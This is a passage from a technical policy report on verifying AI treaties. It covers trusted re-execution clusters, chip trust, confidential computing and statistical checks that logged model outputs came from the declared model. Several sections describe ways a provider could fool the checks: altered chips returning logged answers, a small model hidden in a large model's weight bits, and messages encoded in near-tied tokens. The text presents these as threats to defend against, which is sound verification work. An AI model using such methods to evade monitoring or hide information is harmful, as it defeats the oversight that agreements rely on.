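Cankaya avoids moving the data by putting the three sets of machines inside the provider's own data centre, each behind its own air gap. No confidential data leaves the building, even in encrypted form. However, every monitored data centre then needs its own cluster, and each additional cluster gives the verifier another place to try to extract secrets. A few shared clusters would be easier to guard, but the data would have to be moved to them. Cankaya doesn't choose between the two options and asks what transfer procedure the responsible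 authorities would consider safe enough.

The cluster's location also matters if the agreement breaks down. Harack and colleagues note that a state leaving an agreement might seize any equipment on its territory. If the cluster is in the provider's data centre, the provider could take the verifier's machines and any secret tests stored on them. On neutral ground, both sides depend on the host country, and the provider's records may be there when the agreement breaks down.

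Baker and colleagues expect providers to trust an international body or another third party more readily than a rival state, because it has less reason to steal from them. But a third party may take longer to set up, and it would lack a major state's intelligence agencies to tell it where to look. States could partly make up for this by sharing intelligence with it. An intermediate option is a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to interview the provider's employees, and the cluster's operators could be mixed in the same way. Cankaya suggests that the provider could require inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected state have accompanied inspectors continuously for decades, and Baker and colleagues see this as a model for AI inspections.

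### The precedent of nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Measuring the radiation from a warhead can help show that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement also reveals the warhead's design. Researchers therefore developed information barriers, devices that take the secret measurement, analyse it internally and show the inspector only the conclusion.

Cankaya describes two systems for checking warheads, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET analyses data from a radiation detector with software that the two sides develop together, on simple hardware that both can inspect completely. It reports only whether the warhead passes. TRIS does a similar job with custom hardware built for one operation. This hardware analyses a compressed version of the radiation spectrum in an isolated environment.

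Like the trusted cluster, these systems take in a secret record and release a yes or a no, but they need much less computing. A radiation spectrum is a short list of numbers that a small, simple device can analyse. A cluster that re-runs a large AI model needs chips that are among the most complex objects people make, and neither side can inspect them completely.

By Cankaya's account, arms control researchers spent three decades on the simpler problem of building electronics that both sides could trust, and they failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. Other researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious function in a chip by changing only the distribution of certain impurities in the silicon. The change leaves the layout intact and is almost impossible to see, even with an electron microscope.

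Cankaya therefore recommends that the field largely give up on a processor that both rivals trust. Each side would use its own processor, as with the network tap, and the two would jointly inspect only the splitters, diodes and enclosures that control where data can go.

### What exists so far

In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed trusted clusters among the infrastructure that still had to be built, and they reported that most of the field's open problems were receiving little or no work. The funding they mention was for related work. Donors granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on tamper-resistant devices that would monitor AI chips, and another $2–10 million was announced in 2025 for hardware security mechanisms more generally. They recommend starting with pilot programmes, which could be voluntary commitments by companies or collaborations with government AI safety institutes. World-class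 attackers would then try to break the designs before mass production.

Cankaya's version was still a paper design in 2026, and the draft invites experts to find its flaws before anyone attacks a prototype. Researchers have tested some related parts. In an academic project called TrustGuard, a small device sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world. It repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases the output only if the results agree. The TrustGuard team tested the scheme in simulation and built a prototype of the device. Its design is 3,543 lines of code, short enough to make a mathematical proof of its correctness plausible. But TrustGuard relies on one device that everybody trusts, and two rival states have no such device.

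### Would a provider agree?

A company that spends heavily to keep foreign spies away from its weights may refuse to load them onto machines that a rival state supplied. Cankaya concedes much of this in the draft, calling the arrangement "a dealbreaker" unless the provider can confirm at all times exactly what enters and leaves the verifier's devices.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone might get around the guards, for instance by bribing them, but reply that a provider already accepts this risk in its own data centres. This is a fair answer about the guards, but it does not cover the computers, because a provider would not normally install machines that a hostile intelligence service might have built to steal its secrets.

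A better reply is that the cluster protects the weights best, because they are too large to leave through any output the two sides would plausibly agree on. The objection is stronger for algorithms, encryption keys and facts about customers, but the provider can keep some of these out of the cluster. For example, it could use separate encryption keys for the sampled records, so that a leaked key would decrypt only those records.

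Cankaya also argues that a verifying state that wants to preserve the agreement would endanger it by being caught stealing even once, and that each attempt would have to get past every layer of protection at the same time. This is somewhat reassuring, but Cankaya admits that an attacker could rehearse in secret on a replica of the cluster and wait until the method worked reliably. Deterrence is also weak against leaks that the provider would never notice.

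The provider could reduce the harm from a theft by delaying the check, because a model that the company has already replaced is worth less to a thief. The first checks could therefore use older models while both sides learn whether the cluster works. Harack and colleagues observe that providers will generally prefer a long delay between a computation and its check, while verifiers will prefer a short one. A violation could continue throughout the delay. If both states are providers, each would also have its own secrets in a cluster with the other's machines, so both would have a reason to protect those secrets well.

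Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, might eventually make the room unnecessary. The provider could use one to prove that a committed model produced a given output without putting the weights on the verifier's machines. Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback until the technique matures. In one experiment, a single AI chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens.

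## Making the cluster's results credible to the verifier

The guarded room protects the provider's secrets, but the cluster could still report false matches. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so the provider cannot directly control the results. The AI chips in those computers are the weak point. Different types of chip round intermediate results differently, so the most faithful re-run uses the same type as the original computation. The verifier may suspect that the chip's maker has altered it.

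Suppose Chinese inspectors are checking an American company that runs its models on Nvidia chips. The inspectors can buy the same chips and guard them constantly, but that does not help if the chips were altered at the factory. A hidden function could detect a particular pattern in the input data and then return the logged output without doing the computation. Ordinary tests would not contain the pattern, so they would miss the hidden function. American inspectors re-running work from Huawei chips would have the same problem.

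Such an alteration would be hard to keep secret. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing chip design, because it needs several layers of approval and staff test the chips for anomalies. But a state that worked with the designer from the start might not need to change an existing design.

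### Checking the provider's type of chip

Baker and colleagues propose three ways to check results from suspect chips.

The provider ports its code to chips that the verifier trusts, and the cluster compares their results with those from the suspect chip. To go undetected, any hidden function in the suspect chip then has to give nearly the same answers as an honest computation, or equivalent answers if the program is fully deterministic.

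Porting takes skilled work because developers tune their programs to a particular chip, and the provider may have to repeat the work whenever the code changes. But the verifier does not have to port everything or repeat every entry. It could re-run 1,000 entries on the suspect chips, wait for the results, and then pick 100 at random to repeat on its own chips. If the suspect chips had falsified 5% of the results, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.6%. The remaining weakness is that a falsified result within the tolerance still counts as a match.

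To check that a chip did the work, the verifier calculates how long the computation should take and how much power it should use, then measures both. A chip that skipped the work would finish too early or draw too little power, unless it did useless work as cover. This check requires accurate predictions, and Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's speed and power use among the open research problems. The verifier also needs to know what the chip can really do. If the designer might have published false specifications, inspectors could compare the chip with familiar ones, or take samples apart and work out how many operations the circuits perform in each clock cycle.

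A trusted computer can emulate the suspect chip by imitating it in software, one operation at a time. This avoids the suspect hardware completely, but one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the computing overhead at around 10,000 times. At that rate, a query that occupies one chip for a second would take nearly three hours on comparable hardware, and a training segment that occupied 1,000 chips for an hour would take a cluster of 100 chips more than eleven years. Emulation is therefore practical only for very small pieces of work, and it can imitate only the functions that the verifier understands.

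The verifier can also limit what a suspect chip can do. Baker and colleagues suggest surrounding it with ordinary processors and network chips from trusted suppliers. If researchers find a flaw in the AI chip, the verifier could perhaps have a small number of corrected chips made for the cluster, which would cost far less than correcting every chip in the provider's data centres.

### Comparing independent machines

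If the verifier can't fully trust any single chip, it can run the same entry on machines from several suppliers. Baker and colleagues note that this would expose hidden functions unless their makers had coordinated. Cankaya's cluster does this with three sets of machines.

The comparison's reliability depends on how independent the machines are. Two chip designs from the same factory could share an alteration made there, and two different chips running the same software could share a bug. Cankaya therefore wants separately sourced parts and as little common code as possible. But the machines' results must also match, and the more the machines differ, the more work it takes to make them round numbers in the same way.

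*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) mentions one way to find out which of two machines is wrong when their results differ. The method, replicated execution with refereed disputes, works as long as at least one of the parties running the computation is honest. The referee usually compares hashes of the machines' intermediate states, starting in the middle, and keeps halving the stretch in which they diverge. In a computation of a million steps, about 20 comparisons find the first step at which the machines differ, and the referee repeats only that step. An emulator could be practical here because it would have to run only one step. If that step takes a thousandth of a second on the real chip, an emulator 10,000 times slower would need ten seconds. The method requires machines run by honest parties to match exactly at every step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also points out that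 a single outside party cannot verify the result alone. A state with no machine in the cluster would have to rely on the states that had one.

The two sides also have to decide how many sets of machines must agree. A majority vote would let the provider and a friendly third party outvote the verifier. Cankaya requires all the sets to agree before the cluster releases a verdict. This protects the verifier from a false match, because its own machines have to confirm every match. But the provider could block a true mismatch by rigging its machines to return "match" for a false entry, and the verifier would then receive no verdict.

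The agreed limit on faults that Cankaya proposes to restrict leaks would also restrict this trick. Suppose a cluster issues 1,000 separate verdicts a day and the agreement allows three unexplained failures a year. A provider that falsified 1% of its entries would have to block about ten verdicts a day, so it would probably exceed the year's allowance on the first day.

### Blinded re-execution

Cankaya also proposes a way to use a fast chip without trusting it. The method separates the heavy computation from the comparison, and the fast machine never receives the answer it is supposed to reproduce:

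1. A small, simple device that the verifier trusts receives the record and separates the inputs from the claimed output.
2. It sends the inputs to a fast, untrusted machine, which may contain the same chips that the provider uses.
3. The fast machine does the computation and returns its result.
4. The small device compares this result with the claimed output.

In Cankaya's example, the claimed output is a set of activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates to choose a token. The fast machine receives the model and the tokens and has to return the activations. If it also had the claimed activations, a hidden function could copy them. Each side would have its own pair of devices, so neither would have to trust the other's.

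The small device must work correctly. Cankaya would build it from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, and keep its logic simple enough to prove correct mathematically. A simple design makes correct operation easier to achieve but does not guarantee it. One expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever security researchers had obtained a dedicated security chip, they had broken it.

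The claimed output must not reach the fast machine by another route. In training, the checkpoint at the end of one segment is also the starting point of the next. If the cluster re-ran the later segment first, the fast machine could store that segment's starting checkpoint and return it as the result of the earlier one. The cluster would have to re-run neighbouring segments in order, or clear the machine's memory between them.

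The output must also be hard to guess. A chip could often guess a one-word answer to a customer's question, but it could not guess thousands of activations.

If the provider and the chip's maker work together, they could pass the check without correct computation, even with blinding, because the provider supplies the inputs. This is an exception to Cankaya's argument that blinding leaves correct computation as the only way to pass. Suppose the provider answered its customers with a small model but logged the answers under the name of a large one. It could hide the small model in the large model's weights. If the large model takes up one terabyte and stores each weight in 16 bits, using the last bit of every weight would provide about 62 gigabytes of space, probably with little effect on the large model's answers. An altered chip could extract the small model, run it and return exactly the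 logged answers without having seen them.

This attack would require a very elaborate hidden function, and running the large model as declared on an uncompromised chip from another supplier would expose it. Blinding is therefore an easy way to defend against a chip that copies answers, but the verifier still needs to repeat some of the work on independent machines.

### Should rivals build a processor that both trust?

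These precautions would be simpler if the two sides had a processor they both trusted. Some researchers want to build one, and their most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits beside one or more AI chips inside a sealed enclosure. The processor checks how the chips are used and signs statements about it, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed size. Opening the enclosure erases the secret keys the processor needs to sign these statements.

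In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne favour placing the guarantee processor on the path that data and instructions take into the AI chip, an arrangement they call an interlock. The interlock records or controls what goes in and out, so inspectors have less need to understand or trust the AI chip. They would also like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat a little of the chip's work on the spot. To double-check one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it would need about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

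Petrie and colleagues describe how rival states might trust such a device. They would publish the design, and experts from both sides would review every decision in it. Inspectors would supervise production and destroy randomly chosen devices to compare their circuits with the published design. Baker and colleagues recommend similar joint vetting for monitoring devices in the provider's data centres, and they recommend keeping the design of those devices as simple as possible.

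Cankaya would largely give up on this goal and let each side use its own processor, partly because of the failures in nuclear arms control and because alterations to silicon can be nearly invisible. Cankaya also wants a system that the two sides could install within weeks or months, while securing a supply chain well enough for even one country's security agencies can take years.

The two camps disagree about how much an inspection can find. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that inspectors could detect even subtle analogue alterations by removing the relevant part of a chip layer by layer and scanning each layer under a microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by working on many copies at once, each cut down to a different layer. Cankaya's example of altered impurities suggests that such scans could still miss something. Inspectors would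 also have to show that the published design contains no hidden flaw, because a chip that copied a flawed design would pass the comparison.

Petrie and Aarne support FlexHEG, but they warn that a state could use its place in a joint design team to introduce subtle weaknesses, such as an enclosure that a certain type of laser can defeat. They think state attackers can probably break the best existing enclosures, although they cannot say how much it would cost per device. They estimate that if manufacturers built the device into new AI chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the older ones in frontier AI development. Adding the device to existing servers, for instance by replacing their network cards, would be faster.

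The case for Cankaya's approach is stronger in the trusted cluster, where a few racks of computers can hold a separate set of machines for each side. Baker and colleagues also rely on the verifier's own machines there. A jointly trusted processor would be more useful on the provider's working chips, where tripling the hardware would be expensive, and it could also block forbidden work, which a cluster cannot do. Cankaya's approach also has a political limit, because each side needs a processor it trusts, and a state without its own chip industry may have to rely on an ally for one.

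### Confidential computing as a rival to the cluster

The provider could also avoid a separate cluster by using confidential computing, which Harack and colleagues want for their neutral data centre, on its own chips. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how an outsider checks the report that such a chip produces. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the isolated area in which the program runs.) Applied to a re-run, the procedure would work like this:

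1. The two sides agree on a program that re-runs log entries and reports only whether they match.
2. The provider loads this program into an isolated area on its own chips. As the program loads, the hardware calculates a hash of it.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot reuse an old report.
4. The hardware produces a report containing the hash and the random number. It signs the report with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer put into the chip.
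5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.
6. The provider feeds in the sampled record, and the program returns its verdict.

This approach has several advantages. The provider's weights never go onto a rival's computer, nobody has to build a guarded room, and the re-run can use the same type of chip as the original computation. Chips could also sign a report on the original computation as they ran it, which might make many re-runs unnecessary. The technology already has a market, so businesses have their own reasons to improve it. Gloria Z points to products from Apple, Google and WhatsApp that use it to assure customers that the company cannot read their data. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project to run confidential safety tests with the AI company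 Anthropic and OpenMined.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged existing products better suited to limited checks on a single AI chip than to certifying a whole frontier training run, because support for large groups of chips was not yet ready. Re-running a sampled entry is a limited check, but even that could be difficult because a frontier model usually needs several chips.

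The security record is poor for a system that would have to withstand attacks by a state. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from supposedly isolated areas of a processor by observing its timing and memory use or by disturbing its voltage. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a related Intel security feature in 2020, despite its high security certification. Manufacturers have fixed many such flaws, and some products have become more secure. Breaking into an iPhone's protected software was common in the early 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. Gloria Z adds that a long list of discovered flaws does not prove the whole approach is broken, since every complex system has bugs.

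A more basic problem is that manufacturers designed these features mainly to protect a customer from a dishonest cloud company's software. But under a treaty, the provider owns the chips and can take them to a laboratory, where its engineers can tap the wires between a processor and its memory. Gloria Z calls this kind of attack fairly easy for a state. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

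The manufacturer's keys are harder still to accept. Anyone who can obtain a chip's key or certify a new one can sign a valid report for a computation that never took place, even without the chip. Chinese inspectors checking an American company, for example, would have to believe that the American government could not obtain such a signature from an American manufacturer. With a separate cluster, they would at least rely on a machine they chose.

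Even a genuine report may cover too little. When the security company Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system, it found that settings which affected the program but were missing from the hash were an important source of weaknesses. A provider could use such a setting to change what the agreed program does without changing its hash. A report also describes only one isolated area, and Gloria Z notes that the operator could start a second one on the same machine and run something else there.

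These flaws are expensive to correct because they are in the working chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A trusted cluster needs only a small number of secure machines, which the verifier can replace when someone finds a flaw.

Petrie and Aarne think confidential computing may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. For agreements between states, they suggest using it while more trustworthy hardware is being developed, and combining it with tamper-evident seals, independent sensors and intelligence agencies that look for attempts to cheat.

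## Re-running inference

Two honest runs of the same model on the same prompt often give different answers, even on machines that both sides trust. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to verify inference despite such differences, cites a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The company ran one prompt 1,000 times through the language model Qwen-3-235B, which always picked the most probable next token, so nothing in the program was deliberately random. The runs still produced 80 different outputs.

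If the tolerance is too tight, honest providers will fail the check. If it is too loose, answers from a model that uses less compute than the declared one could pass. The two sides can either remove the causes of the variation or measure it and allow for it.

### Checking one logged response

For each position in an answer, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step uses the scores to pick one token. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, uses the seed to generate a random number for each score, adds each number to its score and picks the token with the highest total. The temperature setting scales the random numbers, so a higher temperature gives more varied answers.

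The cluster checks a logged response as follows:

1. It loads the declared version of the model.
2. It feeds in the prompt and the whole logged answer together.
3. In one pass, the model calculates the scores for every position in the answer, in each case taking the earlier logged tokens as given.
4. The cluster regenerates the random numbers from the logged seed and adds them to the scores.
5. At each position, it compares the token that now has the highest total with the token in the log.

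Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is" and the temperature is 1:

| Candidate | Score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| cold | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| windy | 3.1 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

The logged token should be "cold", although "sunny" has the higher score before the random numbers are applied. Without the seed, the verifier could only conclude that all three words were plausible.

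The cluster feeds in the logged answer instead of generating a new one, because a single different token could make the new answer diverge and the rest of the comparison useless. Feeding in the logged answer is also faster, since a chip can process many known tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones in sequence. Karvonen and colleagues put the difference in throughput at three to five times, so checking an answer takes much less computing than producing it.

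The cluster has to imitate the provider's sampling step exactly, including when it draws random numbers. Some programs draw a single random number per token and use it to pick from the list of probabilities. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the program Ollama may not draw a random number when only one candidate token remains after filtering. If the cluster drew one anyway, it would use the wrong random numbers for the rest of the answer.

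### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers store the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

- (1000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the second 4 gives 1004 again, which again rounds to 1000.
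- 1000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

Real chips keep more digits, but a large model does so many additions for each token that the scores can still differ slightly. These differences are usually too small to change which token is chosen. In the weather example, "cold" leads by 0.3, so a change of 0.001 would not affect the choice. If the lead were only 0.0005, the same change could lead the model to choose "sunny" instead, and every later token would then be computed from different text.

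Several things change the order of addition:

- Batch size. The software divides up the sums differently depending on how many prompts are in the batch. The number depends on how busy the service is at that moment, so the same prompt can give slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. Rinberg and colleagues call this the most common source of numerical noise.
- Chip type and software. Different chips, and different versions of the same program, split up the work in different ways.
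- Parallel layout. When several chips share a model, they have to combine their partial results, and the order depends on how the provider divided the model.

Expert routing can cause larger differences. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In some designs, an expert can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so a token may go to its second-choice expert because other users' tokens have filled its first choice. The re-run then does a different calculation unless the cluster also has the other users' prompts.

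In practice, most tokens are unaffected. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues with the seed fixed, rounding could change the chosen token at only about 2% of positions. They also sent thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's commercial service and again found only a few divergences, concentrated at a small number of positions.

### Making re-runs match exactly

Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible because each cause of variation has a fairly simple remedy. Re-running whole batches with the logged seeds removes the variation caused by deliberate randomness and expert routing, and also by batch size if the software and chips are the same.

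Baker and colleagues' simplest solution to the rounding problem is to use whole numbers, because adding them is exact and the order makes no difference. Developers already use quantization, which converts models' weights to whole numbers, to save computing. The provider would have to run the converted model for its customers too, because the original would produce slightly different answers. Baker and colleagues note that conversion doesn't improve efficiency on Nvidia's H100 chips if the developer already trained the model in an 8-bit format.

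Integer arithmetic still needs a few rules. A number stored in 8 bits can only run from −128 to 127, and some programs replace anything larger with 127. In such a program, (127 + 50) − 50 gives 77, while 127 + (50 − 50) gives 127, so the order of operations matters again. Baker and colleagues recommend letting numbers that are too large wrap around to the bottom of the range, which makes the final result independent of the order. Some steps in a model also involve division, which needs rounding even with integers, so both sides have to use the same rounding procedure.

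Hardware faults are rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies with rates of up to one and up to thirty memory errors per billion hours of operation. The cluster can handle these faults by repeating any computation that gives a large discrepancy.

The provider could also keep ordinary arithmetic and fix the order of addition. Karvonen and colleagues describe kernels that Thinking Machines Lab designed to be batch-invariant. They add up each user's numbers in the same order however many other prompts are in the batch. With the same model, software and type of chip, the cluster could then re-run a single response and require an exact match. Deleted prompts would then no longer spoil the re-runs of other answers in the same batch. (A model whose expert routing depends on the batch would still be a problem.)

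The provider's main objection is likely to be speed. Re-execution needs only a small cluster, but a slower deterministic kernel would slow down all the provider's inference. A former Google engineer quoted by Baker and colleagues explained that graphics chips perform better when their parallel threads can add numbers in whatever order they finish. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, but it had an advantage because Google's own chips had long been deterministic.

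More recent work suggests the slowdown may be acceptable on other chips. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek published batch-invariant and deterministic kernels with its V4 model in April 2026, so a large production model now uses the technique. They describe the loss of speed as "supposedly minimal" but give no figure, which is weak evidence to base a treaty on. A provider would want to measure the slowdown on its own models before agreeing to it.

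Cankaya and colleagues also argue that providers may not need special kernels. When the hardware, kernels and batch size are the same, many fast inference programs give results that are identical to the last bit. The provider could keep its usual software and log these conditions in full, and the cluster would recreate them. This avoids slowing inference but requires more record-keeping, and the cluster needs the provider's type of chip or a very accurate imitation of it. Researchers have modelled the arithmetic of individual parts of Nvidia's chips in software, but nobody appears to have extended this to a whole inference system.

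### Scoring the differences

If exact repetition is too expensive or the two sides use different chips, the cluster can measure how far a logged answer departs from the re-run. Karvonen and colleagues propose a score for each token, called Token-DiFR, which is short for "divergence from reference". It is the gap between two totals:

score = (total of the token that the re-run picks) − (total of the logged token)

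In the weather example, a logged "cold" scores 0, "sunny" scores 0.3 and "windy" scores 2.0. Rounding can easily produce a score of 0.001 but only rarely one of 2.0. Karvonen and colleagues cap very high scores and then average over many tokens, so that a few outliers don't dominate the result.

The cluster next needs to know which averages are normal. It runs the declared model honestly under all the conditions that the two sides have agreed to accept, such as different chips or layouts, and records the scores. It then sets the tolerance so that only a small share of honest batches would fall outside it. (In these tests, a batch is a group of tokens that the cluster scores together.)

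The verifier should insist on doing the "honest" runs in the cluster, because a provider that could supply them itself could use unusually noisy software to widen the tolerance. The provider has to make sure that the runs cover every setup it uses.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. They generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts, first with the declared settings on different chips and then with deliberate deviations:

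- 4-bit weights. The model stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which takes less memory.
- An 8-bit cache. While generating an answer, a model keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens, and this version stores them less precisely.
- A different random seed from the one in the log.
- A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

The first deviation matters most for a treaty, because it saves computing.

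To measure success, they used a statistic called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch gets a worse score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means perfect separation. They also calculated a stricter version that only considers tolerances at which the cluster would wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. This stricter version is more relevant to a treaty, where a false accusation could be costly. It gave these results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

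| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's summary claims an ordinary AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. Under the stricter measure, the cluster needs closer to 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few pages of text.

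The check needs so many tokens because a compressed model usually picks the same token as the original. With 4-bit weights, Qwen3-30B-A3B matched the re-run at 93% of positions. With the wrong seed it matched at 85%, because one token is usually so likely that the seed doesn't change which token is picked.

The cluster can probably detect an invented answer of a few hundred tokens from that answer alone, because about 100 tokens are enough to detect even the right model run with the wrong seed. A ten-token answer contains too little evidence, and so does a single answer from a slightly compressed model. In these cases, the cluster has to combine the evidence from many log entries and report a match or mismatch for the whole set.

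There is no single best way to combine the scores. Rinberg and colleagues note that deviations might be concentrated in one user's answers, in the answers from one chip or in the first token of every answer, and that an overall average could hide any of these. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault in which the program chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the plain average failed to separate the faulty runs from honest ones, but a second statistic based only on the most extreme scores separated them perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using several statistics side by side, though each additional one adds another chance of a false alarm.

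### The choice of chips and software

The method's apparent complete failure to detect the temperature change in the table depends heavily on the hardware. For that result, Karvonen and colleagues combined honest runs on two types of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the newer H200, which widened the range of normal scores. When the provider's chips, layout and software matched the cluster's, the method detected even the small temperature change within a few thousand tokens.

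Using a different chip can affect the average score as much as using the 8-bit cache. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on a single A100 scored about 0.02 on average when the cluster used an H200, and so did runs with the 8-bit cache on an H200. Software can have a similar effect. Honest runs with another popular program, from Hugging Face, differed so much for this model that Karvonen and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. They concluded that it is up to the user whether such a difference is acceptable noise.

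The two sides of a treaty would have to agree in advance on which setups to accept, and the provider would want to allow more of them than the verifier would. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the shortcut of running one reference setup with a small deliberate change, such as the 8-bit cache, and accepting anything that stays within that range. This is easy to administer, but it would let the provider compress its cache without declaring it. It seems better for the cluster to use the same type of chip as the provider, even though the verifier then needs the precautions against altered chips described earlier.

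Some undetected deviations matter more than others. Failing to detect a compressed model would affect compute accounting, because running one saves the provider computing. Raising the temperature by 0.1 saves none, so missing it would hardly affect the accounting.

A small field test suggests that differences in prompt templates, the standard text that a service wraps around each user's prompt, can also cause mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They asked for answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token and no seed is necessary. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, as its advertising implied, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, which it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras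 and DeepInfra were using an older template, which probably explained much of the difference.

A treaty log has to contain the exact text that entered the model, including any template, or entries from honest providers will fail the check. The log also has to cover ordinary traffic at ordinary temperatures, because a dishonest provider could otherwise run the declared model only for requests at temperature zero.

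Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. For one version, they outline a solution in which the provider would log how it arrived at each token and the cluster would run both models. But there are many versions, and each may need its own procedure. The largest model they tested is also much smaller than frontier models, so the token counts may not apply to frontier models.

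### Activation fingerprints

A token gives the cluster very little information, because two different calculations often produce the same token. The model's activations contain far more, but modern language models have at least 4,096 of them per token, too many to store for every answer. Researchers have therefore designed fingerprints that reduce the activations to a few bytes. The provider logs these fingerprints while generating the answer, and the cluster recalculates them during the re-run.

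Ong and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, TOPLOC, which records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC uses one fixed tolerance for all models and does not reliably detect small deviations such as quantization. They propose an alternative, Activation-DiFR, in which the provider and the cluster use a shared seed to generate the same random projection, a set of weighted sums that compresses the long list of activations into a short one. Two lists that were far apart before compression usually stay far apart afterwards, so the cluster can measure the distance between the two short lists.

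Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it separated 4-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly with two tokens and completely with four. For the 8-bit cache it needed about 16, where Token-DiFR had needed thousands. Karvonen and colleagues also retrained the decision rule for TOPLOC's fingerprints and compared how much data each method needed to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999:

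| Model and chips | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same chip type | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same chip type | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different chip types | 7.25 | 32 |

Again, matching chips make the job much easier.

A fingerprint shows that the declared model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could produce an answer by other means, run it through the declared model afterwards and log a correct fingerprint. In the tests, Activation-DiFR could not detect a wrong seed or a changed temperature under the strict measure.

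A provider that does this still has to run the declared model, but it could save a good deal of chip time, because processing a finished text is several times faster than generating it, by Karvonen and colleagues' own figures. Their reply that the provider would save nothing is therefore only partly right. The seed check catches this, because an answer from another source would contain too many tokens that the declared model would not have picked. They recommend using both methods together when the stakes are high.

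### How much information accepted answers could still carry

Any tolerance leaves the provider some freedom in what it sends out. If two tokens are almost tied, the cluster has to accept either, and over many answers the provider could use these choices to encode a message. Rinberg and colleagues studied this problem for the case of an intruder who controls a company's inference server and wants to get the model's weights out. Under a treaty, the provider itself would be sending the message, which could contain the results of undeclared work in a data centre whose traffic the verifier monitors.

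Rinberg and colleagues calculate the most information that a sender could get past the check with any encoding method. If the cluster accepts only one token at a position, the sender has no choice, and the position carries no information. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, and eight allow three. With no check, the sender could use any of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B's vocabulary, which allows about 17 bits. Adding up these amounts over all positions gives the maximum.

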